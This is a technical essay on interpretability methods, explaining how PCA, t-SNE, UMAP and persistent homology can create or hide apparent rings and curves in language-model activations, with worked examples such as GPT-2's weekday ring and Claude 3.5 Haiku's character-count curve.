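If the ends of the line are joined to form a loop, similarity depends only on the shorter distance around it. Moving every point one place along the loop leaves all the distances unchanged, so shifting an eigenvector one place must give another eigenvector with the same variance. A shifted cosine is a combination of $\cos(2\pi t)$ and $\sin(2\pi t)$. Sine and cosine therefore have equal variance, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. An open line lacks this symmetry because a shift pushes a point off the end. Park (2024) derives the same link between shift symmetry and Fourier waves for physical systems on grids of any dimension in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*.

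Each pair of components can look very different in the two cases:

| Components plotted | Open line | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | arch | circle |
| 1 and 3 | S-shaped curve | arch or figure of eight |
| 2 and 3 | loop with two crossed tails | arch or figure of eight |
| 2 and 4 | arch, traced there and back | arch or figure of eight |
| 3 and 4 | curve with several crossings | circle, traced twice |

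For the cycle, the exact shape of a mismatched pair depends on where each wave starts.

The loop in components two and three of an open line is the most worrying entry for anyone looking for rings. These components are $\cos(2\pi t)$ and $\cos(3\pi t)$, and when they are plotted against each other, the middle two thirds of the line forms a closed loop. Seven evenly spaced points on the line go around the center in the right order, except that the first and last swap places. Weekdays spaced evenly along a line would therefore look a lot like a slightly noisy ring.

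GPT-2's weekday ring is in the second and third components, but it probably isn't this loop. Its first component tracks intensity, whereas an open line's would run steadily from Monday to Sunday. If the days formed an open line and intensity took up the first component, the line's two slowest waves would fall in the second and third components and form an arch rather than a ring. The days also appear in calendar order, with no swap.

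### Random walks, genetic maps and brain recordings

A random walk in high dimensions meets the condition that every step goes in a new direction, because random steps there are nearly perpendicular. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the cosines and the $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ shares for such walks. They simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the projections closely matched the predicted Lissajous curves. The results hold for almost any distribution of steps with zero mean, provided that the steps vary in far more dimensions than there are steps. If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component follows the drift and the others behave as they would without it.

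When principal component analysis was applied to a network's weights over the course of training, the variances of the components resembled those of a random walk with drift, both for a linear model and for the image model ResNet-50. A smooth curve in a plot of these components is therefore little evidence of an orderly training process. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that turning points in such plots may be only Lissajous effects. It sensibly treats the trend in its own plots as meaningful because a separate measure, the loss on inputs unlike the training data, shows the same trend.

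Activations can also follow a random walk from layer to layer, because each layer of a transformer adds an update to the residual stream and those updates could be unrelated. The forum post *The purposeful drunkard* points out that finding such a walk means finding no pattern in how the layers process the data. With a few dozen layers and thousands of dimensions, a PCA plot of the walk would still be a smooth curve.

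Geneticists long disputed how to interpret similar waves. As *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* recounts, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues mapped principal components of human genetic variation across Europe and interpreted the gradients as traces of ancient expansions. Novembre and Stephens (2008) then showed that similar gradients can arise without any expansion if people tend to be genetically closer to those who live nearby. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) describes how this local correlation produces periodic shapes that can hide the signs of a specific migration, and proposes a version of PCA that corrects for it. The gradients can mislead even when an expansion did occur. When François and colleagues simulated farmers spreading across Europe, the gradients often ran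 perpendicular to the direction of travel.

In neuroscience, the usual name for these waves is phantom oscillations, from a 2023 paper by Shinn. In a commentary on it, Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain that PCA gives oscillating components for signals that are smooth in time or space, and for brief signals that start at slightly different times. The effect of the timing differences is easy to derive. If $f$ is a single bump and each recording shifts it by a small amount $\delta$, then

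$$f(t-\delta)\approx f(t)-\delta f'(t)+\tfrac12\delta^2 f''(t).$$

The slope $f'$ goes up and then down, like one cycle of a wave, and $f''$ has one more swing. The leading components oscillate even though neither the bump nor the shift does. The recordings have coordinates of roughly $-\delta$ and $\tfrac12\delta^2$ along $f'$ and $f''$, so they form another parabola.

Dyer and Kording suggest that methods with fewer restrictions than PCA can sometimes describe the data better, but they don't think these methods solve the problem. They cite work showing that jPCA, a variant designed to find rotations in brain activity, can detect rotations that do not exist.

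### Telling a line from a cycle

A few checks can distinguish an open line from a cycle, and most of them need only the components that PCA has already produced. The table gives the expected pattern for a random walk and for a random walk that has to return to its starting point:

| Component | Open walk: cycles over the range | Open walk: share of variance | Closed walk: cycles over the range | Closed walk: share of variance |
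|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 61% | 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 15% | 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 1½ | 7% | 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 2 | 4% | 2 | 8% |

One can plot each component against the label and count the waves. If every component has its own frequency, and slower waves have more variance, smoothness along an open line is enough to explain the plot. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) uses this pattern as the sign of phantom oscillations when examining networks trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. In those networks, the first two components of the embeddings for proton number include a split between even and odd numbers. An even-odd split is the fastest wave that whole numbers allow, and smoothness alone would give it the least variance. So the paper seems right to conclude that these networks learned more than a smooth ordering.

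Two components can have similar variances without forming a cycle. In the House data, the second and third eigenvalues were close, at 0.0076 and 0.0063, because the two parties had similar internal spreads, and there was no ring. A real cycle can also be missed, because PCA sorts components by their measured variance, and sampling noise makes a truly equal pair come out unequal.

Measuring distances in the full activation space is a better way to check whether the ends meet than looking at a plot. The ends of an open line coincide exactly in a plot of components two and four, although they are the two points farthest apart in the full space. In a real weekday ring, Sunday and Monday should be about as close as Monday and Tuesday.

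Changing the sampled range is probably the most informative check. On an open line, the slowest wave always covers half a cycle over the sampled range, so that half cycle lasts 100 years for the years 1900 to 1999 and 50 years for 1900 to 1949. A wave that tracks the last digit of the year would keep its ten-year period in both cases. Sampling two full periods of a true cycle should trace the same circle twice, whereas an open line would get longer.

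Passing all of these checks shows only that a candidate has a closed order in which similarity falls smoothly with distance. The closed random walk in the table passes the tests on a single range and gives a perfect circle in its first two components, although its steps are random apart from the requirement that the walk close. A useful null model must therefore preserve the data's smoothness.

None of this takes much computing once researchers have the activations. PCA on $n$ centroids in $d$ dimensions needs roughly $n^2d$ operations when $n$ is smaller than $d$. For 150 centroids in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 90 million operations, which take well under a second.

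### Waves predicted from word statistics

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the smoothness of the activations, which may explain the waves, to the text that models learn from. It starts with word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word based on the words that occur near it. Earlier work had shown that the principal components of such embeddings are approximately the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that records how much more often each pair of words occurs together than it would by chance.

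Karkada and colleagues assume that this excess depends only on the separation between two words in time or space. "March" and "May" would then have the same excess as "June" and "August". Under this assumption, the derivations above apply to the word vectors. Months form a cycle, so they give equal pairs of sines and cosines, while years form an open line.

For an open line with positions from $-1$ to 1 and similarity $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$, a component with frequency $k$ has amplitude

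$$a=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}} .$$

The allowed frequencies depend on $\sigma$, which sets how slowly similarity falls off. With $\sigma=2$, the first two components have frequencies of about 1.84 and 3.19. These give exactly the horseshoe of Diaconis and colleagues, after adjusting for the interval here being twice as long. As $\sigma$ grows, the frequencies approach $\pi/2$ and $\pi$, which give the parabola. The same formula can therefore describe both years in a language model and members of Congress.

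The predicted curves closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components vary slowly across the map, as the theory predicts for two dimensions. The slowest waves form the overall circle or arc, and the faster ones appear as ripples when a plot includes a third dimension.

This suggests some caution about one of GPT-2's three calendar circles, the one for years of the 20th century. The theory predicts an open curve for these years, because 1999 does not lead back to 1900. Months and weekdays do repeat, so we should expect a closed ring for each.

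Karkada and colleagues took a co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 words and deleted the 144 entries for pairs of months, which seemed to produce the circle. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, leaving out "May", which has other meanings. Deleting the entries barely affects the pattern because many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

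These waves follow from real regularities in language, and they match predictions about amplitude and frequency as well as general shape, so I would not call them errors of PCA. But a circle is less informative about the network's later computation, because simple word embeddings have the circle too, and they have no later layers. The theory is exact only for word embeddings, which can't adjust a word's vector to its context. It does not explain why, in a language model, the months become more circular through the layers when the context makes clear that "May" is a month.

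### A rippled curve that a model computes with

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a case where they could follow the later computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku can predict where each line will break in text with a fixed line width. To do so, it has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input is tokens with no character counts.

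The researchers averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and in the first three, the averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix. By itself, this is weak evidence of special structure, because the first six components of an open random walk capture 91% of its variance.

A linear probe could also predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), but as Gurnee and colleagues point out, this does not imply that the model stores the count along a straight line. On the ideal open curve derived above, the first cosine alone predicts position with an $R^2$ of $96/\pi^4\approx0.986$. The close match between the two values is a coincidence, but the ideal curve shows that a good linear fit is weak evidence against curvature.

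The similarities between counts are harder to attribute to smoothness alone. Vectors for nearby counts were similar, those for more distant counts had negative similarity, and those for still more distant counts had positive similarity again, a pattern Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. In a centered random walk, similarity never returns to positive after turning negative. The researchers reproduced ringing by taking 150 vectors around a circle, each similar only to its neighbors, and keeping only the five leading dimensions. It also appeared when they simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracted to its near neighbors and repelled by all the others.

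Keeping only a few principal components could introduce ringing in the same way. But Gurnee and colleagues also found ringing among the trained probes and the decoder directions, neither of which comes from a PCA plot. This suggests that the model itself fits the counts into a few dimensions.

They argue that the model gains two things from this arrangement. One is resolution. A straight line with 150 distinguishable positions would need some very long vectors, whereas a curve can separate neighboring counts while keeping all the vectors at similar lengths. The other is the ability to compare two counts. If the model stored the character count $i$ and the line width $k$ on a single axis, an inner product would give a multiple of $ik$, which has no peak when the two match. On a circle, with angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_k$, the inner product is

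$$\cos\theta_i\cos\theta_k+\sin\theta_i\sin\theta_k=\cos(\theta_i-\theta_k),$$

which is largest when the angles are equal. Rotating one of the circles moves the peak, so the model can detect when the count is a few characters short of the width.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) that do something very similar. In the residual stream, the probes for character count and line width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one of these heads applied its weights, the best-matching pairs had a similarity close to 1, with the count slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer produced almost none of this structure. Several heads used different offsets, and together they gave a finer estimate of the space left on the line.

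Interventions support the same account. Removing the count subspace from an early layer raised the loss substantially only when the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. Doing this within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

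These experiments are strong evidence that the model uses the curve, but weaker evidence that it needs every wave in it, because replacing a whole position in the subspace changes the slow and fast waves together. A more direct test would flatten only the fast waves and measure whether the model began to confuse neighboring counts. The evidence that the model uses the curve comes from the attention heads and the interventions. The PCA plot doesn't add to it, because PCA would show waves for almost any smoothly ordered set of averages.

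## What t-SNE and UMAP distort

PCA only rotates and projects, so two points can never be farther apart in a PCA plot than they are in the full space. t-SNE and UMAP have no such limit. They give each point a position in the plane, then adjust the positions to keep close neighbors in the full space close on the map. Researchers often use them to display thousands of activations or latents, and they are fairly good at showing which points form groups. They are much less reliable for deciding whether a group forms a ring, because they can split a ring that exists in the full space or arrange points in a ring when the full space has none.

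### How t-SNE places points

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), starts by turning distances into probabilities. For each point $x_i$, every other point $x_j$ gets a probability of being its neighbor:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)} .$$

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The user chooses a perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ at which $2^{H_i}$ equals it, where $H_i$ is the entropy, in bits, of the probabilities $p_{j|i}$. Perplexity is roughly the effective number of neighbors. It would be 30 if 30 neighbors were equally likely and all other points had probability zero. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values. The algorithm then averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ and divides by the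 number of points $n$, which gives $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$.

On the map, where the points have positions $y_i$, similarity follows a different formula:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{\big(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\big)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}\big(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\big)^{-1}} .$$

This similarity is called heavy-tailed because it falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. The heavy tail compensates for the lack of room in a plane, where only three points can all be equally far from one another, compared with 11 in ten dimensions. It lets the map place moderately distant points far apart without raising the loss much. If we ignore the normalizing sums, distances of 1, 2 and 3 times $\sigma_i$ in the data match distances of about 0.8, 2.5 and 9.4 on the map, so gaps grow much faster on the map than in the data.

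Finally, gradient descent moves the points to minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

Separating two true neighbors increases the loss a lot, because $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ is small, while putting two unrelated points side by side increases it only slightly. For points in different groups, $p_{ij}$ is usually close to zero, so the loss barely depends on how far apart the groups end up.

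### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, start from a graph that links each point only to its $k$ nearest neighbors, 15 by default. The link from $i$ to $j$ has weight

$$w_{i\to j}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\;d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbor. The nearest neighbor therefore always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. The algorithm sets $\sigma_i$ so that the weights from each point add up to $\log_2 k$. It then combines the two directions of a link as if they were independent probabilities, so two weights of 0.5 become 0.75.

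The loss compares each combined weight $w_{ij}$ with a heavy-tailed similarity $v_{ij}$ on the map:

$$\sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\log\frac{w_{ij}}{v_{ij}}+(1-w_{ij})\log\frac{1-w_{ij}}{1-v_{ij}}\right].$$

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. Computing the second term exactly would involve every pair of points. For 36,864 latents, there are about 679 million pairs but at most 553,000 links. UMAP therefore samples the second term. Each time it pulls two linked points together, it also pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen points. Current t-SNE programs use their own shortcuts and run about as fast.

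Many t-SNE programs used to start from random positions, whereas UMAP by default starts from Laplacian eigenmaps, which use the waves that vary most slowly across the neighbor graph as coordinates. For points on a ring, these waves are a sine and a cosine, so UMAP starts from a circle.

### A circle that comes out as a knot

Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, showed that the starting positions can determine whether these methods preserve the overall shape of the data. They sampled 7,000 points from a circle, with noise of one thousandth of its radius, and changed only the starting positions, leaving all other settings at their defaults. From random positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangle with several breaks. When t-SNE started from PCA and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps, both recovered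 the circle.

The failure occurs because the forces are so local. In t-SNE with a perplexity of 30, the neighbors that significantly affect each point cover about 1.5° of the circle, and UMAP's 15 neighbors cover about 0.8°. Both algorithms can lay out each short stretch correctly, but their losses contain almost no information about which stretches belong on opposite sides. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that UMAP's updates refine the global structure of an informative start but can't create it from a random one.

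The successful maps are weaker evidence for t-SNE and UMAP than they appear, because the PCA and Laplacian eigenmaps initializations had already recovered the circle before either algorithm moved a point. PCA initialization can also give t-SNE a poor starting view. It uses the first two components, but GPT-2's weekday ring is in the second and third, so t-SNE would start with the ring nearly edge-on.

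Kobak and Linderman found the same dependence in three datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 biological cells. They measured how well distances on the map correlated with distances in the full space, and how well maps of random subsamples agreed with the map of the whole dataset:

| Method and start | Correlation of distances | Agreement between maps |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.18 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.33 |
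| t-SNE, PCA | 0.28 to 0.66 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| UMAP, random | 0.14 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.98 |

Maps can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. In one dataset, t-SNE initialized with PCA produced maps with an agreement of 0.92, but their distances correlated with the real ones at only 0.28.

### Sizes, gaps, clumps and false rings

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson ran t-SNE on simple datasets with known structure. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size on the map. This happens because of the adjustable widths. If every distance within an isolated cluster grows tenfold, so does every $\sigma_i$, and the probabilities stay the same. UMAP has a similar problem because it assumes that the data are spread evenly over a manifold. *On UMAP's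 true loss function* (2021) cites earlier work showing that this assumption spreads out dense regions on the map.

The distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot are also unreliable. Wattenberg and colleagues placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50, t-SNE showed this arrangement well, but at lower values the clusters looked equidistant. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the arrangement well.

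Pure noise can look clustered too. In one test, 500 random points from a single 100-dimensional Gaussian formed distinct clumps at a perplexity of 2. Higher perplexities removed the clumps, but they can introduce other errors. Wattenberg and colleagues also placed a tight group of 75 points inside a group of 75 that was 50 times as spread out, both in 50 dimensions. At a perplexity of 50, the outer group became a circle around the inner one because its points were all about the same distance from the center, not because anything in the data was one-dimensional. A ring of tokens around a dense cluster could have the same cause, so this explanation is worth ruling out first.

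t-SNE can also break a real loop. A trefoil knot is a single closed curve in three dimensions, so the right output is a circle. In five runs at a perplexity of 2, t-SNE gave a circle twice and introduced breaks three times. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs gave the same picture.

### Exaggerated clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a t-SNE map can't show how strongly the data cluster. Suppose every squared distance between two different points increases by the same constant $C$. This multiplies each term in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The probabilities don't change, so t-SNE can produce the same maps as before. A large enough $C$ makes all the points nearly equidistant, but t-SNE can still produce the same well-separated clusters.

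This applies to rings as well. On a heptagon of radius 1, squared distances between different days range from 0.75 to 3.80. Adding $C = 100$ to each leaves the two farthest days only 1.5% farther apart than the two nearest, but the map can stay the same. Independent noise in many dimensions has nearly this effect, since it adds about the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that t-SNE can therefore filter out high-dimensional noise and reveal faint structure. But the map doesn't show how faint the structure is. Reducing the data with PCA first makes the cancellation inexact, although the researchers still found similar maps for datasets with very different cluster strengths.

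They also took 200 equidistant points and produced completely different maps by changing the squared distances between them by at most 1%. They chose these changes deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. In another test, adding a single point at the mean of 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions made the clusters disappear from the map. In so many dimensions, two points in a cloud are about $\sqrt2$ times as far from each other as from the center, so the new point became the nearest neighbor of most of the others.

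One of their tests used RoBERTa language-model embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points near the middle of the data halved the t-SNE map's silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups. Adding 1,100 distant outliers left the topic clusters intact, because t-SNE absorbed the outliers into them. In their preliminary tests, UMAP was also unstable for nearly equidistant points, but adding a single point did less damage than it did with t-SNE.

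Some of this distortion is unavoidable in two dimensions, whatever the algorithm. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, prove that for nearly all neighbor graphs on $n$ points, keeping neighbors close and other points apart requires a number of dimensions that grows with $\log n$. Cycles are among the few exceptions, so a plane can show a ring faithfully. Most other data will have no faithful map in two dimensions, and t-SNE and UMAP will produce a distorted one.

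### Are the maps still useful?

Biologists have argued about these distortions more than interpretability researchers have. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbors on the map with its 30 nearest in the full space. The average Jaccard distance (the share of the combined neighbors that appear in only one set) was above 0.7, so typically fewer than 14 of the 30 matched. When they ranked cell types by distance from each other, the rankings on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the full space. In groups of cells that were equidistant in the full space, the ratio of the longest to the shortest distance grew 4-fold to 200-fold on the map.

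Chari and Pachter also say that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. This is a worst-case figure, since points on a circle need only two. In their best-known demonstration, a neural network fits cells into the outline of an elephant. By their measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE or UMAP did. They conclude that such maps are counterproductive even for exploration.

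In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the elephant-shaped map's scores but argue that those scores measure the wrong thing. They computed how often a point's ten nearest neighbors on the map had the same cell type. t-SNE and UMAP scored above 90%, while the elephant and a two-dimensional PCA plot scored below 62%. They also measured recall, the share of a point's true nearest neighbors that are still its neighbors on the map. Recall was above 15% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 5% for the other two, but no method reached 40%. Many of the cell-type labels came from clustering the same data, which could have favored maps that show clusters, but a simulated dataset with known types gave the same result.

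The defense of t-SNE and UMAP is convincing for groups of cells, because the maps usually put a cell near others of its type, even if those are not its exact nearest neighbors. Lause and colleagues agree that the maps distort distances, and recommend them only for forming hypotheses that researchers then test in the full space.

This defense doesn't cover the arrangement of the groups, which determines whether they form a ring. If a map separated the seven weekdays perfectly but placed them in random order, nearly every token's neighbors would still be tokens for the same day. The map would score close to 100% even though it had lost the ring.

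### Maps of latents and what they support

In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) used a layered version of UMAP to organize 36,864 latents from an SAE for the small language model SmolLM2. They had another language model write a short description of each latent from the 16 contexts that activated it most, turned the descriptions into vectors, and mapped these. The map has clusters for punctuation, programming symbols and other themes, and seems a sensible way to browse a large SAE.

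But distances on this map reflect similar wording in the descriptions, not similar decoder directions or co-activation. Latents for Monday and Thursday could appear close together just because both descriptions mention days of the week. The map is therefore evidence that many latents have descriptions about punctuation, but not direct evidence about the shape of any feature. Marcílio-Jr and Eler also suggest that points far from any dense group may be rare concepts. That inference is risky because t-SNE can easily hide outliers and UMAP gives even an isolated point one link at full weight.

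*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, applies UMAP to the decoder directions themselves. Nearby latents on such a map probably have similar directions, which can be checked by computing their cosine similarities. The paper calls this use "primarily exploratory and qualitative", which is about right. It also proposes comparing the maps of models trained on different data to see how the extra data changed the arrangement. That comparison would first require knowing how much the map varies between runs for a single model.

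Default settings also make a small ring hard to see among thousands of latents. If a weekday feature has seven latents and UMAP uses 15 neighbors, each latent links to the other six and to at least nine outside the ring. Adjacent and opposite days would all be linked, so the order of the days would depend on differences in link weight.

### Checking a map

Repeating the layout with several seeds takes little compute, but at least some runs should start from random positions, because runs that all start from the same PCA plot will tend to agree whether or not the plot is informative. If a ring appears from only one kind of start, the data may still contain it, as the noisy circle did, but the map isn't independent evidence of it. Researchers should also show every run, not just the most attractive one.

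The range of perplexities should depend on the size of the groups. With 100 tokens for each weekday and a perplexity of 30, nearly all of a token's effective neighbors can be the same day, which leaves the order of the days almost undetermined. Perplexities above 100 would force the neighborhoods to include other days. This may be why a perplexity of 50 worked for Wattenberg and colleagues' clusters of 50 points but not for clusters of 200. For large samples of cells, *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) recommends a perplexity of about 1% of the sample size, along with PCA initialization. But *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) notes that no obvious parameter moves t-SNE or UMAP smoothly from preserving local structure to preserving global structure.

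Recall is a useful score because it needs no labels. The recall expected by chance is about $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbors among $n$ points, or 0.1% for ten neighbors among 10,000 points. A recall of 15% is far better than chance, although most of the true neighbors are still missing. An average over the whole map can hide a badly distorted region, so it helps to also compute recall for the candidate's own points. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a tool for finding distorted parts of a map and helping to choose the settings.

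For a labelled ring, comparing distances in the full space is more direct than using any map, for example to tell a cycle from an open line. Seven weekday centroids have only 21 distances between them. Without labels, researchers can use persistent homology to look for a loop in the original distances.

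## Finding loops and holes with persistent homology

Persistent homology looks for loops using the distances between points, without drawing a map or using labels. It joins points that are close together, gradually raises the distance that counts as close, and records which loops appear and how long they last. It easily detects a clean ring, but a little noise in each of a language model's thousands of dimensions can make the loop almost undetectable. One search of GPT-2's latents with this method failed to find even the calendar rings.

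### How a loop appears and disappears

To build a Vietoris–Rips complex from a set of points, we choose a threshold $r$ and join any two points whose distance is at most $r$ with an edge. We then fill in any triangle whose three edges are present, and likewise any larger group of points in which every pair is joined. The construction depends only on the distances between points, so rotating or shifting the data does not change the complex.

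A loop is a closed chain of edges that the filled triangles do not cover. If the edges connect all the points, the number of independent closed chains is the number of edges minus the number of points, plus one. Each filled triangle lowers this number by one, unless other triangles have already covered its boundary.

For example, seven points can be spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. The distance between points $k$ steps apart is then $2\sin(\pi k/7)$, which is 0.868 for neighbors, 1.564 for two steps and 1.950 for three.

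| Threshold | Edges | Filled triangles | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.868 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.868 to 1.564 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.564 to 1.950 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| 1.950 and above | 21 | 35 | 0 |

The third row has 14 − 7 + 1 = 8 independent closed chains. The seven triangles, each joining three consecutive points, remove seven of them and leave the one that goes around the center. A triangle that covers the center must have at least one edge of length 1.950. The loop therefore has its birth at 0.868 and its death at 1.950, which gives a lifetime of 1.08 and a death-to-birth ratio of 2.25.

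A persistence diagram shows each loop as a point, with its birth on the horizontal axis and its death on the vertical axis. Short-lived loops lie close to the diagonal and are usually sampling artifacts. A barcode shows the same information with one bar per loop.

Persistent homology finds no loop in seven points that are all equally far apart, because every edge and every triangle appears at the same threshold. This is an advantage over tests in a plane, where seven dog breeds with perpendicular directions can look like a heptagon in some projections even though they form no ring in the full space.

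The loop appears earlier when there are more points on the circle. *Exact multi-parameter persistent homology of time-series data* (2022) derives that the loop in a regular hexagon is born at the length of the side and dies at the length of the shortest diagonal, which are 1 and 1.732 at radius 1. Twelve evenly spaced months would give 0.518 and 1.732. *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle* (2015) analyzes a continuous circle at every threshold. *Persistent Cup Product Structures and Related Invariants* (2022) restates that paper's result that the loop lasts until the threshold reaches a third of the circumference, which again corresponds to a straight-line distance of 1.732.

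The same construction can detect cavities, such as the inside of a sphere, but it sometimes adds cavities that the data don't have. Between thresholds of 1.732 and 2, every pair of the hexagon's six points is joined except the three opposite pairs. The filled triangles then form the surface of an octahedron, which encloses a cavity, even though the points lie on a flat ring.

### Why noise hides the loop

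Suppose each of the seven points is a token's activation in a model with 4,096 dimensions, and every coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.05$. The noise in each coordinate is small, but the noise vector has a length of about $0.05\sqrt{4096} = 3.2$, over three times the radius of the circle.

Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, prove that if two points are $\delta$ apart without noise, their expected squared distance with noise in $d$ dimensions is

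$$\delta^2 + 2\sigma^2 d .$$

Here $2\sigma^2 d = 20.48$, so typical distances become $\sqrt{0.753+20.48}\approx 4.61$ for neighboring days and $\sqrt{3.802+20.48}\approx 4.93$ for the days farthest apart. The ratio between them falls from 2.25 to 1.07.

Individual distances vary randomly by about 0.05 around these values, which shortens the loop's lifetime further. The loop can't form until the last of the seven neighboring pairs has joined, and it usually ends soon after the first of the longest edges appears. Its lifetime is then only about 0.2, down from 1.08.

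Persistent homology is stable, meaning that if no distance changes by more than some amount, no birth or death shifts by more than that amount. This theorem doesn't help here because the noise adds about 3 to every distance. In two dimensions, noise does damage mostly by pushing points into the middle of the circle, which fills the hole early. In thousands of dimensions, the middle stays empty, but all the distances become nearly equal, as they are for seven unrelated categories.

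Damrich and colleagues measured this effect with 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1. They scored each result by the difference between the two longest loop lifetimes, divided by the longest. The score was zero if no loop had a death-to-birth ratio of at least 1.25. With noise of 0.25 per coordinate, they found no persistent loop using ordinary distances above about 30 dimensions. The noisy weekday ring above would also score zero, because its ratio is 1.07.

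### Averaging, projection and spectral distances

If the tokens have labels, averaging is the simplest remedy. The centroid of 100 independent tokens has a tenth of the noise, which restores most of the ring:

| Points | Neighboring days | Farthest days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.87 | 1.95 | 2.25 |
| Single tokens, noise in 4,096 dimensions | 4.61 | 4.93 | 1.07 |
| Centroids of 100 tokens, noise in 4,096 dimensions | 0.98 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
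| Single tokens, noise in only 20 dimensions | 0.92 | 1.98 | 2.14 |

The last row shows why researchers usually project the data first. Projecting onto twenty fixed dimensions that include the plane of the ring would remove nearly all the noise. PCA removes less because it selects directions in which the noise is large by chance. With only seven points, it removes none, because six components already preserve every distance between them.

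The number of components kept in the projection can also decide the result. In Damrich and colleagues' tests, keeping fewer components than the shape needed lost the loop, and keeping many more brought back the noise, so the method worked well only if one already knew the right number. Keeping too few can also create a false loop. Components two and three of an open line form a ring with crossed tails, which persistent homology would detect as a loop. Keeping the first component as well would open the ring.

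Damrich and colleagues recommend changing the distances instead. They link each point to its nearest neighbors, 15 in one of their examples, and imagine a walker moving along these links at random. Diffusion distance compares where walkers starting from two different points are likely to be after $t$ steps. Effective resistance is based on the average number of steps a walker takes to get from one point to the other and back, with a correction for large graphs. Both distances are small if many routes connect two points, so a single stray link across the ring barely affects them, even though it can greatly shorten the shortest route.

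The weekday example shows how this could help. With 100 tokens per day and the same noise as above, two tokens for the same day are typically 4.53 apart, compared with 4.61 for adjacent days and 4.79 for days two steps apart. Most of a token's 15 nearest neighbors would belong to the same day, a few to adjacent days, and almost none to any other. A random walker would therefore tend to pass through the week in order, even though the distances look almost equal. With much less noise, the method could fail because all the links would stay within a day, leaving seven disconnected groups.

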